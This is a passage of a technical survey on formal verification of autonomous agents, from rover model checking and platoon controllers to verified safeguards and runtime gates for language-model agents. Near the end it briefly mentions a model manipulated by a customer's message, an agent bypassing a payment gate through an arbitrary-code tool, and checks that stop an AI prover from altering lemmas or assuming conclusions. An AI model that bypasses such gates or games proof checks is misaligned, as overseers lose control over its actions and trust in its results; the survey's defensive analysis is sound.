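| What JPF checked | States | Memory | Time |
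|---|---|---|---|
| Both threads together | 183,132 | 953 MB | 12 min 24 s |
| Condition checker, under the assumptions | 53,215 | 256 MB | 4 min 49 s |
| Main thread, against an assumption | 13,884 | 119 MB | 1 min 16 s |

The largest check therefore needed less than a third of the states. On the design, the number of states fell nearly sevenfold, from 3,630 to 541. There, a learning algorithm built the assumption in five rounds, using counterexamples to correct its earlier attempts. The saving on the code is probably smaller because the random driver calls the condition checker in ways that the real main thread never would.

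These figures come from a case that JPF could also check as a whole system. With more threads or a more complicated plan, the whole-system check ran out of memory, and Giannakopoulou and colleagues do not report whether separate checks would have succeeded. The result applies to the Java translation, so the C++ code on the rover still needs a separate argument.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu later applied the approach to a larger program, OpenSSL, an encryption library with about 74,000 lines of C. They had no design to start from, so they used a tool that extracts finite-state models from the code and refines them whenever a counterexample is a false alarm. Checking the components separately took about a hundredth of the space that the same tool needed to check the whole program. They got their best results on OpenSSL with symmetric rules, which give every component its own assumption and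 add a premise about the runs that all the assumptions exclude.

A premise can fail even when the system is correct. In *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu applied the same rule to test runs of the rover's components and found a component that departed from its design. The departure did not break the property, so a model checker examining the whole system would not have reported it. Developers may regard this as a false alarm or as an early warning, since a later change elsewhere could cause the departure to break the property.

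Some of the earlier methods for agent programs fit the same rule, with a structured environment model as A in the first premise. When M₂ includes a human driver, nobody can check the second premise in advance, so a runtime monitor has to replace that check.

### Road junction rules with a hand-written correspondence

*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) uses UPPAAL and AJPF, as the platoon study does, but has no theorem to combine the results. The vehicle follows three rules from the UK Highway Code. Under rule 170, drivers should watch for road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, and rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road at a give-way sign.

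The team modelled the vehicle, the junction, the sign, the road users and the gap as timed automata. They then used the vehicle's automaton as the design for a Gwendolen program. UPPAAL verified 18 properties of the automata, each in 0.01 seconds or less. AJPF verified 12 properties of the program in 6 to 10 seconds each, exploring 703 states each time.

Some properties have a counterpart at the other level:

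`A[] (RoadUser1.RU_crossing_RJ imply (not AV.AV_entered_RJ))`

`[] (D(av,enter) -> ~B(av,road_user(1,0)))`

The first, for UPPAAL, states that the vehicle has never entered the junction while a road user is crossing. The second, for AJPF, states that the agent never enters while it believes there is a road user in a particular square.

A hand-written table links the two levels. For instance, it pairs the message "busy" in the automata with the program's perception of a road user and its belief that the junction is busy. Some elements have no counterpart at the other level, such as the automata's clocks and the program's separate plans for different rules.

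Nobody checked that paired elements behave alike, and in at least one place they do not. When there is no safe gap, the vehicle in the timed model waits and then looks for road users again. The agent in the published program keeps checking for a gap and enters as soon as one appears, relying on its earlier belief that nobody is crossing. Unless some other input corrects that belief, the vehicle could drive at a pedestrian who has since stepped out. UPPAAL cannot detect this because the vehicle in its model looks again, and the property checked in AJPF holds because it concerns only what the agent believes. An extra AJPF property could expose the difference by requiring the agent to look for road users between finding no gap and entering.

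Two of the AJPF properties are meant to show that the agent applies the right rule. The first is

`(B(av,sign(0,2)) & B(av,stopped)) -> [] G(av, enter_roadjunction_rules170_171)`

The formula has no "always" at the front, so it applies only to the start of each run. Because the agent has not stopped yet at that point, the formula is true whatever the program does later. With "always" in front, it would fail at a give-way sign, where the agent also records that it has stopped but then adopts the goal for rules 170 and 172.

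Four UPPAAL properties concern time, such as the requirement that the clock reads between 1 and 5 units while the vehicle waits. The Highway Code gives no such figures, so Alves and colleagues chose them. They conclude that the time limits are reasonable and could inform a digital version of the Highway Code. The check shows only that the model stays within the limits they wrote into it.

Alves and colleagues acknowledge that checking the model and the program separately rules out verifying them as one system. However, separate checks let a team implement the same design in another language or repeat either check alone. AJPF's traces also record which rule the agent followed, which could help investigators after an accident. Both checks are automatic and fast, but the example covers only one vehicle at a junction of nine squares and leaves out speeds and trajectories.

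### Adding a spatial controller to the platoon

The lane-change controller that Kamali and colleagues added in 2018 shows how much of the platoon's verification still holds after the system changes. In this controller, a vehicle's reservation is the road it needs to operate safely, which is its own length plus its braking distance. A claim is space it requests in the next lane. If the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller can turn it into a reservation. The vehicle then counts as being in both lanes until it has moved over.

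Some results carried over from earlier work, while others needed a new check:

| Result | Method | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the agent program | AJPF | Reused from 2017 |
| Reservations never overlap | Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant | Reused from a proof about general motorway traffic |
| The new controller is a case of the general one | Argument on paper | New |
| Time limits for joining and leaving | UPPAAL | Checked again |
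| No deadlock, and vehicles can join and leave | UPPAAL | Checked for the new model |
| No potential collision during a lane change | UPPAAL | New |
| The agent exchanges the same messages as before | Argument on paper | New |

The general proof assumes that every vehicle keeps its distance and that none turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps another vehicle's space. The new controller cannot break the second condition, because it tests for an overlap before its only transition from claim to reservation. A platoon built with this controller cannot break it either, because the other parts only restrict what the controller does. But every other vehicle on the road must also meet both conditions, and human drivers often follow too closely or move into a gap that is too small.

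Reusing the AJPF results avoided repeating the slowest part of the work, but every new component needs a simplified version for each existing tool. The spatial controller has one version without clocks or positions for the agent check, and another for UPPAAL in which yes/no variables replace the positions. Kamali and colleagues only sketch proofs that these versions are adequate.

### A verified safety agent on a nuclear inspection robot

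Most of a robot's software may be too complicated to verify. *Safe-ROS* leaves that software unverified and adds a small safety system that can override it. The test robot is a four-wheeled Scout Mini, which inspects a nuclear waste store. Standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS) plan its route and drive it, using probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce unsafe movements.

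Two other programs guard against this. The first is the one-plan Gwendolen agent described earlier, which requests a stop when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The second is a Python orchestrator that receives every velocity command before it reaches the wheels. It normally forwards the command unchanged, but after a stop request it sends a velocity of zero instead.

AJPF checked the agent. For the orchestrator, the team wrote a model in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that each method meets a stated contract. The central contract has two parts:

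`ensures stop_requested ==> out == Twist(0, 0, 0)`

`ensures !stop_requested ==> out == msg`

Here `msg` is the incoming command and `out` is the outgoing one. Dafny proved this contract and those of the other two methods automatically. However, the robot runs the Python program, and nobody proved that the program behaves like the model.

The written description of the Python program differs from the model in a way that matters for safety. In the description, the robot resumes normal driving when no new stop requests arrive, whereas in the model it resumes only after a message cancels the request. If the safety agent crashed just after requesting a stop, the robot in the description could start moving again while the one in the model would stay still, so a proof about the model does not cover this failure.

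The contract is also weaker than the requirement it is based on, which covers current as well as new velocity commands. In the model, a stop request changes a stored value but sends nothing to the wheels until the next velocity command arrives. If the navigation software froze while the robot was moving, the orchestrator would never send the zero-velocity command.

The team tested the complete robot on a mission with three inspection points. In simulation, the safety agent intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time an obstacle came too close. These tests are the only evidence that the agent, the orchestrator and the navigation software work together. The team acknowledges that they have no formal argument for the system as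 a whole and that a robot may stop in a dangerous place.

This arrangement scales well in that the amount to verify does not grow with the navigation software. But the safety system has to be independent of that software, and on the test robot the two share a laser scanner and a computer. A faulty scanner could give the planner wrong data and disable the safety system at the same time.

### Contracts that carry probabilities

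*Safe-ROS* has proofs and tests but no rule for combining them. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) supplies such rules. Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in the proof assistant Lean, a series of simulations, or an assumption that the user states openly.

Every piece of evidence provides a minimum probability p that the contract holds, along with a confidence c in that minimum. For a proof, p is 1. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

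p₁ + p₂ − 1

and the confidence is c₁ × c₂. For example, if the brakes meet their contract with a probability of 99% and the distance sensors meet theirs with 96%, both do so with at least 95%. If the confidence in each figure is 99.9%, the confidence in the result is about 99.8%. The formula for the probabilities holds even if the brakes and sensors tend to fail together. Multiplying the confidences requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

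The first case study is an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three distances, and a Lean proof confirms that this makes the result accurate if the radar and the laser are both accurate, whatever the camera's reading.

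Both sensors' conditions are met in 35% of the simulated situations. In those situations, the perception contract follows from the proof and the manufacturers' guarantees, so the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool had established that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the guarantees. More simulation could not raise the result above 99%, because the team assumed a probability of 99% for the brakes.

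The second case is a drone flying along a wall in the wind. The proven part covers 53% of situations, so the same eight hours of simulation can cover about twice as many. The bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, roughly halving the remaining uncertainty.

Writing the proofs takes much of the effort. The team spent considerable time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude Code to get them right. The proofs about components cover only simple code without loops.

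The link between design and code is strong inside the simulator, which runs the same components that the contracts describe, but weaker where the simulator has to imitate the real world. For instance, it models the reading from the braking system's camera as the true distance plus random noise. The percentages also depend on how often each situation occurs in the simulation, so a car sold in a rainy country would need a new calculation.

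### Choosing between the arrangements

The five cases differ most in what would reveal a mismatch between the parts:

| Case | What would reveal a mismatch | Main work by hand | Scale of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| K9 rover | A failed premise when JPF checks the code | Marking events in the code and writing drivers | Two threads in about 7,000 lines of Java |
| Road junction | A person comparing the model with the program | Writing the program and the table of correspondences | One agent with 703 states |
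| Extended platoon | A person reviewing the simplified components | Simplifying components and arguing that they are adequate | A leader and four followers |
| Safe-ROS | A test that happens to trigger it | Modelling the orchestrator | One agent with a single plan |
| ScenicProver | A failed proof or simulation, unless an assumption hides it | Writing contracts, proofs and assumptions | One car or drone in a simulator |

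The rover's arrangement has the strongest link between design and code, but it could not simply replace the platoon's. JPF has no clocks, so it could check that the leader waits for a gap before agreeing, but not that a vehicle joins within 90 seconds. It would also need the leader's program, not just an automaton. A team could use assume-guarantee reasoning for the order of events and keep UPPAAL for the deadlines, but they would still need evidence that the timed model matches the code.

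## Proving or testing that code follows its model

The most direct way to show that a whole-system model matches the code is to prove it, which also removes the need to search the program separately for each property. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Recording what the code does in tests and comparing the recordings with the model takes less work, but it can only reveal a mismatch, not rule one out.

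### Refinement in IronFleet

A program refines a model if every behaviour of the program corresponds to a behaviour of the model. This is trace inclusion with a map from the program's states to the model's. The map is needed because the program stores bytes where the model has abstract facts. One step of the program may correspond to one step of the model, to several or to none.

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, in *IronFleet*, used refinement to verify two networked systems. One keeps copies of a service on several machines so that it survives failures, and the other is a database that spreads its entries over several machines. They explain the method with a lock that machines pass among themselves, much as a platoon leader lets one vehicle at a time join or leave. There are three layers:

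- **Specification.** A list of the machines that have held the lock, in order. Each step adds a machine to the end.
- **Protocol.** Each machine records whether it holds the lock, and a number. The holder can give up the lock by sending a transfer message with the next number, and the recipient then takes it.
- **Implementation.** The program that each machine runs, with fixed-size integers and messages made of bytes.

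To prove that the protocol refines the specification, an engineer defines a function that turns any state of the protocol into a list. The engineer then proves that the protocol's starting state gives an allowed starting list, and that every step of the protocol matches zero or more allowed steps of the specification. For example, sending a transfer message can match zero steps, and accepting it can match one.

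The proof about steps usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one transfer message is on its way. If the network delivers an old transfer message a second time, a machine that has already passed the lock on could take the lock again while another machine holds it. That step breaks the invariant, so the proof cannot succeed until the programmer makes machines ignore messages with old numbers. Because the proof considers one step at a time, it covers any number of machines, whereas each UPPAAL check covers one platoon size.

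A second proof shows that the implementation refines the protocol. Among other things, it must show that the receiver decodes exactly the message the sender encoded and that integers never overflow. The team wrote all three layers in Dafny, whose verifier checked both proofs.

The proofs treat each machine's cycle of receiving, computing and sending as a single step, although the machines' cycles overlap. To justify this, Hawblitzel and colleagues require every cycle to finish receiving before it starts sending. The events of overlapping cycles can then be rearranged into separate cycles without changing what any machine receives, computes or sends. Dafny checks that the code obeys the rule, but the argument that the rule is sufficient was made only on paper. A Gwendolen agent's reasoning cycle is similar in that it collects messages before it carries out a step.

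Users must still trust the specifications, a short main loop, Dafny, the .NET compiler and runtime, Windows and the hardware. They must also assume that nobody tampers with network messages. The two main specifications are only 85 and 34 lines long, so a sceptic can read them.

The project took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. Its 5,114 lines of executable code needed 39,253 lines of proof, or nearly eight per line of code. Apart from unverified parts such as the client, both systems worked the first time the team ran them. But the method is meant for new code in a language suited to proof. A team with an existing Gwendolen program would first have to rewrite it or define the agent interpreter in the prover's language.

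### Generating a verified safeguard with VeriPhy

The model of a moving machine also has to describe physics, and no proof about code can establish how a robot really moves. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan et al., 2018) therefore combines proofs with tests that run during operation. The tool takes an unverified controller and a model that an engineer has proved safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion. It produces an executable program, called the sandbox, that supervises the controller.

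In their example, a robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, because the robot then cannot reach the obstacle before the next decision. It always allows the robot to stop. The theorem is that d never becomes negative. In each cycle, the sandbox does the following:

1. It asks the unverified controller for a speed.
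2. It tests whether the model allows that speed. If not, or if rounding makes the answer uncertain, it sets the speed to zero.
3. It reads the sensors and tests whether the distance has changed in a way the model permits. If not, it reports a violation and leaves the loop.

At 25 centimetres per second and 0.22 seconds per cycle, εV is 5.5 centimetres. When the team gave a real robot a faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle, the sandbox took over at about 4.6 centimetres and the robot stopped at about 2.6 centimetres.

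A chain of proofs connects the model to the machine code. The first step proves that the sandbox keeps the robot safe if its calculations use exact real numbers. The next replaces each real number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. The last uses CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The final theorem is that the robot is in a safe state as long as the sandbox has reported no violation of the physical model and has not run out of memory.

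This theorem relies on the cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines in total, and on definitions that the team translated by hand from one to the other. It also relies on a handwritten parser, the arithmetic solver, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The unverified controller must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

The guarantee no longer holds when the physical test fails, for example because an obstacle rushes towards the robot. Stopping is provably safe only if the world behaves as the model describes, so no attempt to recover after that point is guaranteed to work.

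An agent program could replace the unverified controller. VeriPhy would then make the agent's unsafe choices harmless while the physical assumptions hold, but would prove nothing about the agent's reasoning. Safe-ROS has a similar arrangement, but no proof about its running orchestrator. Neither arrangement ensures progress. If an agent always proposed a forbidden speed, the robot would stand still, so liveness properties still require evidence about the agent program.

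### Running the specification itself

Another way to close the gap between model and code is to run the model. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) compares two ways to run verified models in software that reconfigures itself. A trusted compiler can turn the models into code, or a trusted virtual machine can execute them directly. Direct execution removes the need for separate evidence for generated code.

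vGOAL offers direct execution for agents. A vGOAL specification contains each agent's beliefs and goals, rules for choosing actions and sending messages, the effects of each action and the safety requirements. An interpreter runs the specification to make decisions. A translator turns the same specification into a graph for the model checker NuSMV or, if the specification gives probabilities, for the probabilistic model checker Storm. *Model Checking of vGOAL* argues mathematically that the graph is equivalent to the specification, and applies the method to a logistics system with three mobile robots.

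The translator uses the interpreter's decision-making procedure to find each state's successors. As with AJPF, a mistake in that procedure affects both the check and the running system, and the model checker can detect its consequences. The rest of the translator has to be trusted. For instance, when it reaches a state it has already processed, it reuses the stored successors. A state includes beliefs and goals but not messages, although messages can change what an agent does. Reusing the successors is therefore correct only if the agents can never be in the same state with different messages waiting.

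Users also have to trust the listed effects of actions, such as whether a robot can drop a package, because they are part of the environment model.

### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Trace validation tests whether logs from a program's run fit its model. It needs no proof and works with ordinary code. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies it to models in TLA+, a language for describing systems as state machines. Programmers add commands to the code that log both important events, such as sending a message, and changes to the variables that appear in the model. After a test, a script merges the logs from all the machines, and the TLA+ model checker, TLC, searches for a run of the model that fits the merged log.

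Logs are often incomplete, since a value may be too large to record or encrypted. TLC then tries every value that the model permits. Write S for the set of finite runs the model allows, and T for the set of runs that fit the log, with any values in the gaps. The log passes if

S ∩ T ≠ ∅

or, in words, if at least one run belongs to both sets. Requiring T ⊆ S, as refinement does, would be too strict, because T also contains runs with values that the program never had.

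Suppose a manager program may commit a transaction only when every participant has reported that it is ready. The model keeps a set of the participants that have reported, but the program only counts the reports. If one participant repeats its report after a timeout, the program counts it twice and commits too early. No run of the model matches a log of this execution, so TLC rejects the log.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in all six programs they examined, but not every mismatch was a bug. One program passes a token around a group of machines to detect when they have all finished their work. Its log recorded sending and receiving the token separately, while the model treated both as one step, so the team changed the logging. The program also let a machine send a message to itself, which the model unnecessarily forbade. The third mismatch was a bug that kept the machines passing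 the token after all but one of them had finished.

The largest case was Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. Its engineers wrote a model from the existing code and corrected the model by comparing it with runs from the test suite. Model checking then found serious safety violations in the model, and new tests based on the counterexamples confirmed previously unknown problems in the code. Trace validation is now part of the automatic tests for every new version.

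A passing log shows only that one run was compatible with the model, and the next run may not be. A finite log also cannot establish that something eventually happens. Sparse logs are weaker evidence because TLC may fill a gap with a value that hides an error. At the extreme, a log that records only its own length passes if the model has any run of that length. Detailed logs are also faster to check. With 16 participants in the transaction example, TLC explored 91 states when the log contained everything and about 557,000 when it contained only event names.

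Kamali and colleagues could use this method to link the leader's program to its automaton, the connection for which they have the least evidence. They could log the leader's messages in simulations and rover tests, then check that the automaton can produce each logged sequence.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

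| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One sentence in the study puts the number of tool bugs at four, but its table lists three, which fits the total of 16.

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Most of its bugs came from false assumptions about how those two behave. Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it received half of one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a protocol that can lose and duplicate messages, so a duplicate could overwrite newer data. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified program. The code computed the right answer, but the proof did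 not cover memory use, and the code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement that the server carry out each request only once, even if the request was repeated. The server did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug.

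The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool could miss the error message and report that the program was correct, even if the program contained a false assertion.

The team spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the verified systems, looked specifically for protocol bugs, and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. The total bug counts are not comparable, because the verified systems were research prototypes with fewer features and users.

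All 16 bugs were in or near the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, which typically have only a few hundred lines of code. Testing can therefore focus on a small amount of code, and the team's own test kit detected 13 of the bugs. In a platoon, the corresponding code includes the abstraction layer and the radio software.

Fonseca and colleagues also recommend deliberately introducing errors into the code to test whether verification detects them. This would be easy with AJPF. An engineer could delete the stopping plan from the Safe-ROS agent and rerun the check. If the property still held, that would show the check had never exercised the plan.

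### AI-written proofs and AI judgements

Proofs account for about 86% of the lines in IronFleet, and AI can now write proofs of this kind. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested this on Iris, a framework for proofs about programs whose threads share memory. An expert can take hours or days to prove one lemma in Iris. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and all 217 in a verification of Rust's standard libraries. Earlier automated systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks, most of which were easier.

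For each lemma, the agent writes a complete proof. The kernel of the proof assistant Coq checks whether the proof is valid, so users do not have to trust the language model. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent receives the error and tries again, up to thirty times. Additional checks prevent the agent from skipping a lemma, altering its statement or assuming the conclusion as an axiom.

They must still trust the statements, which people had already written for these experiments. A capable AI prover would also have proved the altered IronFleet server correct, because the server still met its specification. As proofs take less effort, more of the remaining work is in specifications, models of the environment and interfaces. None of these experiments involved BDI programs.

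A language model can also assess code without producing a proof. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) have a model write an English specification for each function, based largely on what the function's callers expect. The model then works through the code a few lines at a time, predicting what is true after each block, and reports a potential bug if the result does not meet the specification. In a C compiler written by AI, this revealed a function that rejected the keyword `nullptr` because of a faulty test on the first letter. A specification based on the function's own code had repeated the mistake.

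FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines, taking at most two days per system. To exclude false alarms, it reports a bug only if it can write a test that triggers the bug. It has no equivalent safeguard against missing bugs. In a preliminary experiment, the language model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If ten consecutive steps were each that reliable and their errors were independent, all ten would be correct only about 87% of the time.

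When FM-Agent finds nothing wrong with a function, the result is a judgement, whereas a proof that Coq accepts is a theorem about the stated specification. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it could miss errors that depend on how an agent's intentions interleave. It is well suited to finding bugs before a team attempts a proof.

### What to repeat after a change

Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, who verified Verdi's main protocol, call re-verification "inevitable". How much work it takes depends on the method:

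| Method | After a change to the code | After a change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon theorem | Run AJPF and extract the automaton again, then run UPPAAL if the automaton differs | Run UPPAAL for new durations, and repeat everything for new kinds of events |
| Refinement | Repair the proof that the code refines the protocol | Repair both refinement proofs, and usually the code |
| VeriPhy | Nothing, if only the unverified controller changed | Prove the model safe again and generate a new sandbox |
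| vGOAL | The code is the specification | Generate the graph and check it again |
| Trace validation | Record new runs and compare them | Check the model and compare the runs again |

A safety argument often combines several of these methods with tests, and a team can easily lose track of which evidence is out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Labels on each claim identify the model or property behind it, the assumptions to monitor and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence.

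After a change, the team collects the monitors' logs, any incident reports and the differences between the old and new models, then classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Invalid or uncertain claims need new evidence, starting with those that are most important for safety or easiest to renew. An easy claim may only need another run of a model checker, while a complicated one may need new modelling and human review.

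So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design-time part of this process, for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. When a property or result in PRISM changes, their software automatically rebuilds the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still have to update the links to RoboChart, the other verification tool, by hand.

The classification is only as reliable as the record of what changed. For example, the AJPF results that Kamali and colleagues reused in 2018 would count as uncertain until someone compared the old and new agent programs.

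## Agents that depend on learned components and language models

A Gwendolen agent's program is a set of plans that an engineer can read and AJPF can run. Verification is harder when a neural network turns camera images into the facts that a controller or agent relies on, or when a language model makes the decisions itself. These models get their behaviour from training examples. There is often no written specification to check them against, and nobody can test every possible image or text input.

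### What a perception network has to get right

Researchers can verify some networks directly. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents methods for checking temporal properties of agents built on neural networks, including networks that carry information from one step to the next. Verification is undecidable in general for properties without a time limit, so these methods cannot settle every case.

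Direct verification also works only for networks of modest size. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore leave the network out and calculate from the rest of the system what the network would have to do for the system to be safe. Their test case is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

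The team modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as finite-state machines. In the simplest version, the plane is in the left, centre or right band of the taxiway and heads left, straight or right. The network can report any of these nine combinations at any moment, regardless of the plane's true state. The team then computed the weakest assumption with the method that Giannakopoulou and colleagues had applied to the K9 rover.

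Suppose the plane is in the right band and heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would make the angle too large, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible readings:

- right band, heading right (the correct reading)
- right band, heading straight
- centre band, heading right

In this situation the network can misjudge either the position or the heading without causing danger. Such requirements are easier to meet than a requirement that every reading be correct, and engineers can test them on single labelled images. If the camera and network together meet all the requirements, they satisfy the assumption.

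Assume-guarantee reasoning needs a proof that they do. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible, because nobody can precisely model the camera, the light and the weather. They use the assumption as a runtime monitor instead. The monitor cannot refer to the plane's true position, since the system has only the network's estimate of it, so the team computed a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. It remains small when the bands get narrower:

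| Distance bands | Possible readings | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The seven states in the first row match the seven combinations of band and heading that the plane can safely reach. The monitor can track the plane by dead reckoning, without measuring its position, because the starting point is known, each reading leads to a known command, and in the model each command moves the plane in a known way. If the wheels slip on a wet taxiway, the monitor's state no longer matches the plane's position, and it may accept a reading that sends the plane off the edge. The guarantee therefore depends on both the monitor and the model of the plane's motion.

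The team estimated how often the monitor would intervene by measuring the network's errors on 11,108 images and putting the resulting probabilities into PRISM. They also verified in PRISM that the monitored system never breaks the two safety rules in the model. But the probability that the network violates the assumption at least once approached 1 as the journey got longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway when this happens, but a vehicle driving 5 metres behind another in a platoon would need a different response.

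### The program of a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, ordinary code sends the model a prompt that contains the task and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment function. The model outputs text, which may include a tool call. If it does, the code makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model.

The program of such an agent therefore consists of ordinary code, prompts and a model. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) add tool descriptions, stored memories and policies to this list. They also point out that part of the program may change during a run, because an agent can revise its memory and instructions or write new code. A check made before the run does not cover those changes.

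Nobody can enumerate the model's replies. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 to the power 40 possible sequences of ten words. But most of these differences do not matter to the surrounding code, which responds only to the tool the model requests and the values it supplies. This suggests a division of the work:

1. Treat the model's output as open input, as in an open environment.
2. Check exhaustively that the surrounding code obeys its rules whatever the output is.
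3. Enforce at run time what the check cannot establish.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) follows this division. It does not describe the language model's internals and relies only on the surrounding system's ability to intercept every tool request before it takes effect. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies a workflow under the stronger assumption that a language-model step can produce the result its specification requires whenever the step's conditions hold. This allows stronger conclusions, but they depend on an assumption about the language model, which nobody has verified.

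The result also depends on whether code or the language model controls the order of the steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops and branches belong in ordinary code and that the language model should handle only the steps that need judgement. If a model chooses each next step correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 1,000 steps in a row right about 37% of the time. A better model raises this figure but does not guarantee a correct sequence.

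### A refund in three steps

Consider an agent that handles refunds with three tools: `get_order` looks up an order, `check_return` asks the warehouse whether the item has arrived, and `refund` pays the customer and ends the run. The rule is that no refund goes out before the warehouse has received the item. The language model chooses the next tool, and a short piece of ordinary code, the gate, allows or refuses each request:

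| Recorded so far | `get_order` | `check_return` | `refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Order found | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Item received | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

To check the gate, a verification tool replaces the language model with a free choice among the three requests, and each tool's answer with a free choice between success and failure. The payment goes ahead in only one of the nine combinations of record and request, so the rule holds whatever the model writes, even if a customer's message has manipulated it. A program model checker could run the gate's real code this way, much as AJPF runs a Gwendolen program.

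However, this check omits the order numbers. Suppose the customer has returned order 4821, and the model then requests a refund for order 5077. The gate has "item received" on record, so it issues the refund. To prevent this, the gate has to store the returned order's number and compare it with the one in the request. There are too many order numbers for the checker to enumerate, but it only needs to track whether the two numbers are equal. The gate compares the numbers themselves at run time.

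Barke and Murali describe a similar agent in operation. It looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and requests a refund of 127, although the customer has not yet sent the item back. A monitor blocks the payment, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

Checking the gate cannot show that a customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund, because the free choice lets the model request `get_order` forever. The safety rule can also fail if the agent can bypass the gate. For example, if another tool runs arbitrary code that can reach the payment system, the agent can make a payment without going through the gate. Recorded facts can go out of date too. Barke and Murali describe an agent that checks a calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later, when the slot may no longer be free. A gate can prevent this by requiring a fresh check before booking.

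### Agentproof: a graph taken from the workflow

Several programming frameworks let developers define an agent as a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as a tool call, a language-model call or a human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it before the agent runs. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests reveal the mistake only if they include an ordinary email, whereas Agentproof reports the dead end and a path that leads to it.

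Agentproof has six structural checks:

- The workflow can reach every exit.
- An exit is reachable from every step that can occur.
- No step except an exit is a dead end.
- Every branch out of a routing step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

Developers can also write rules about the order of events. Agentproof turns each rule into a small automaton and searches all combinations of graph node and automaton state. The search follows every branch, whichever one the language model would choose, so the graph over-approximates the model's decisions.

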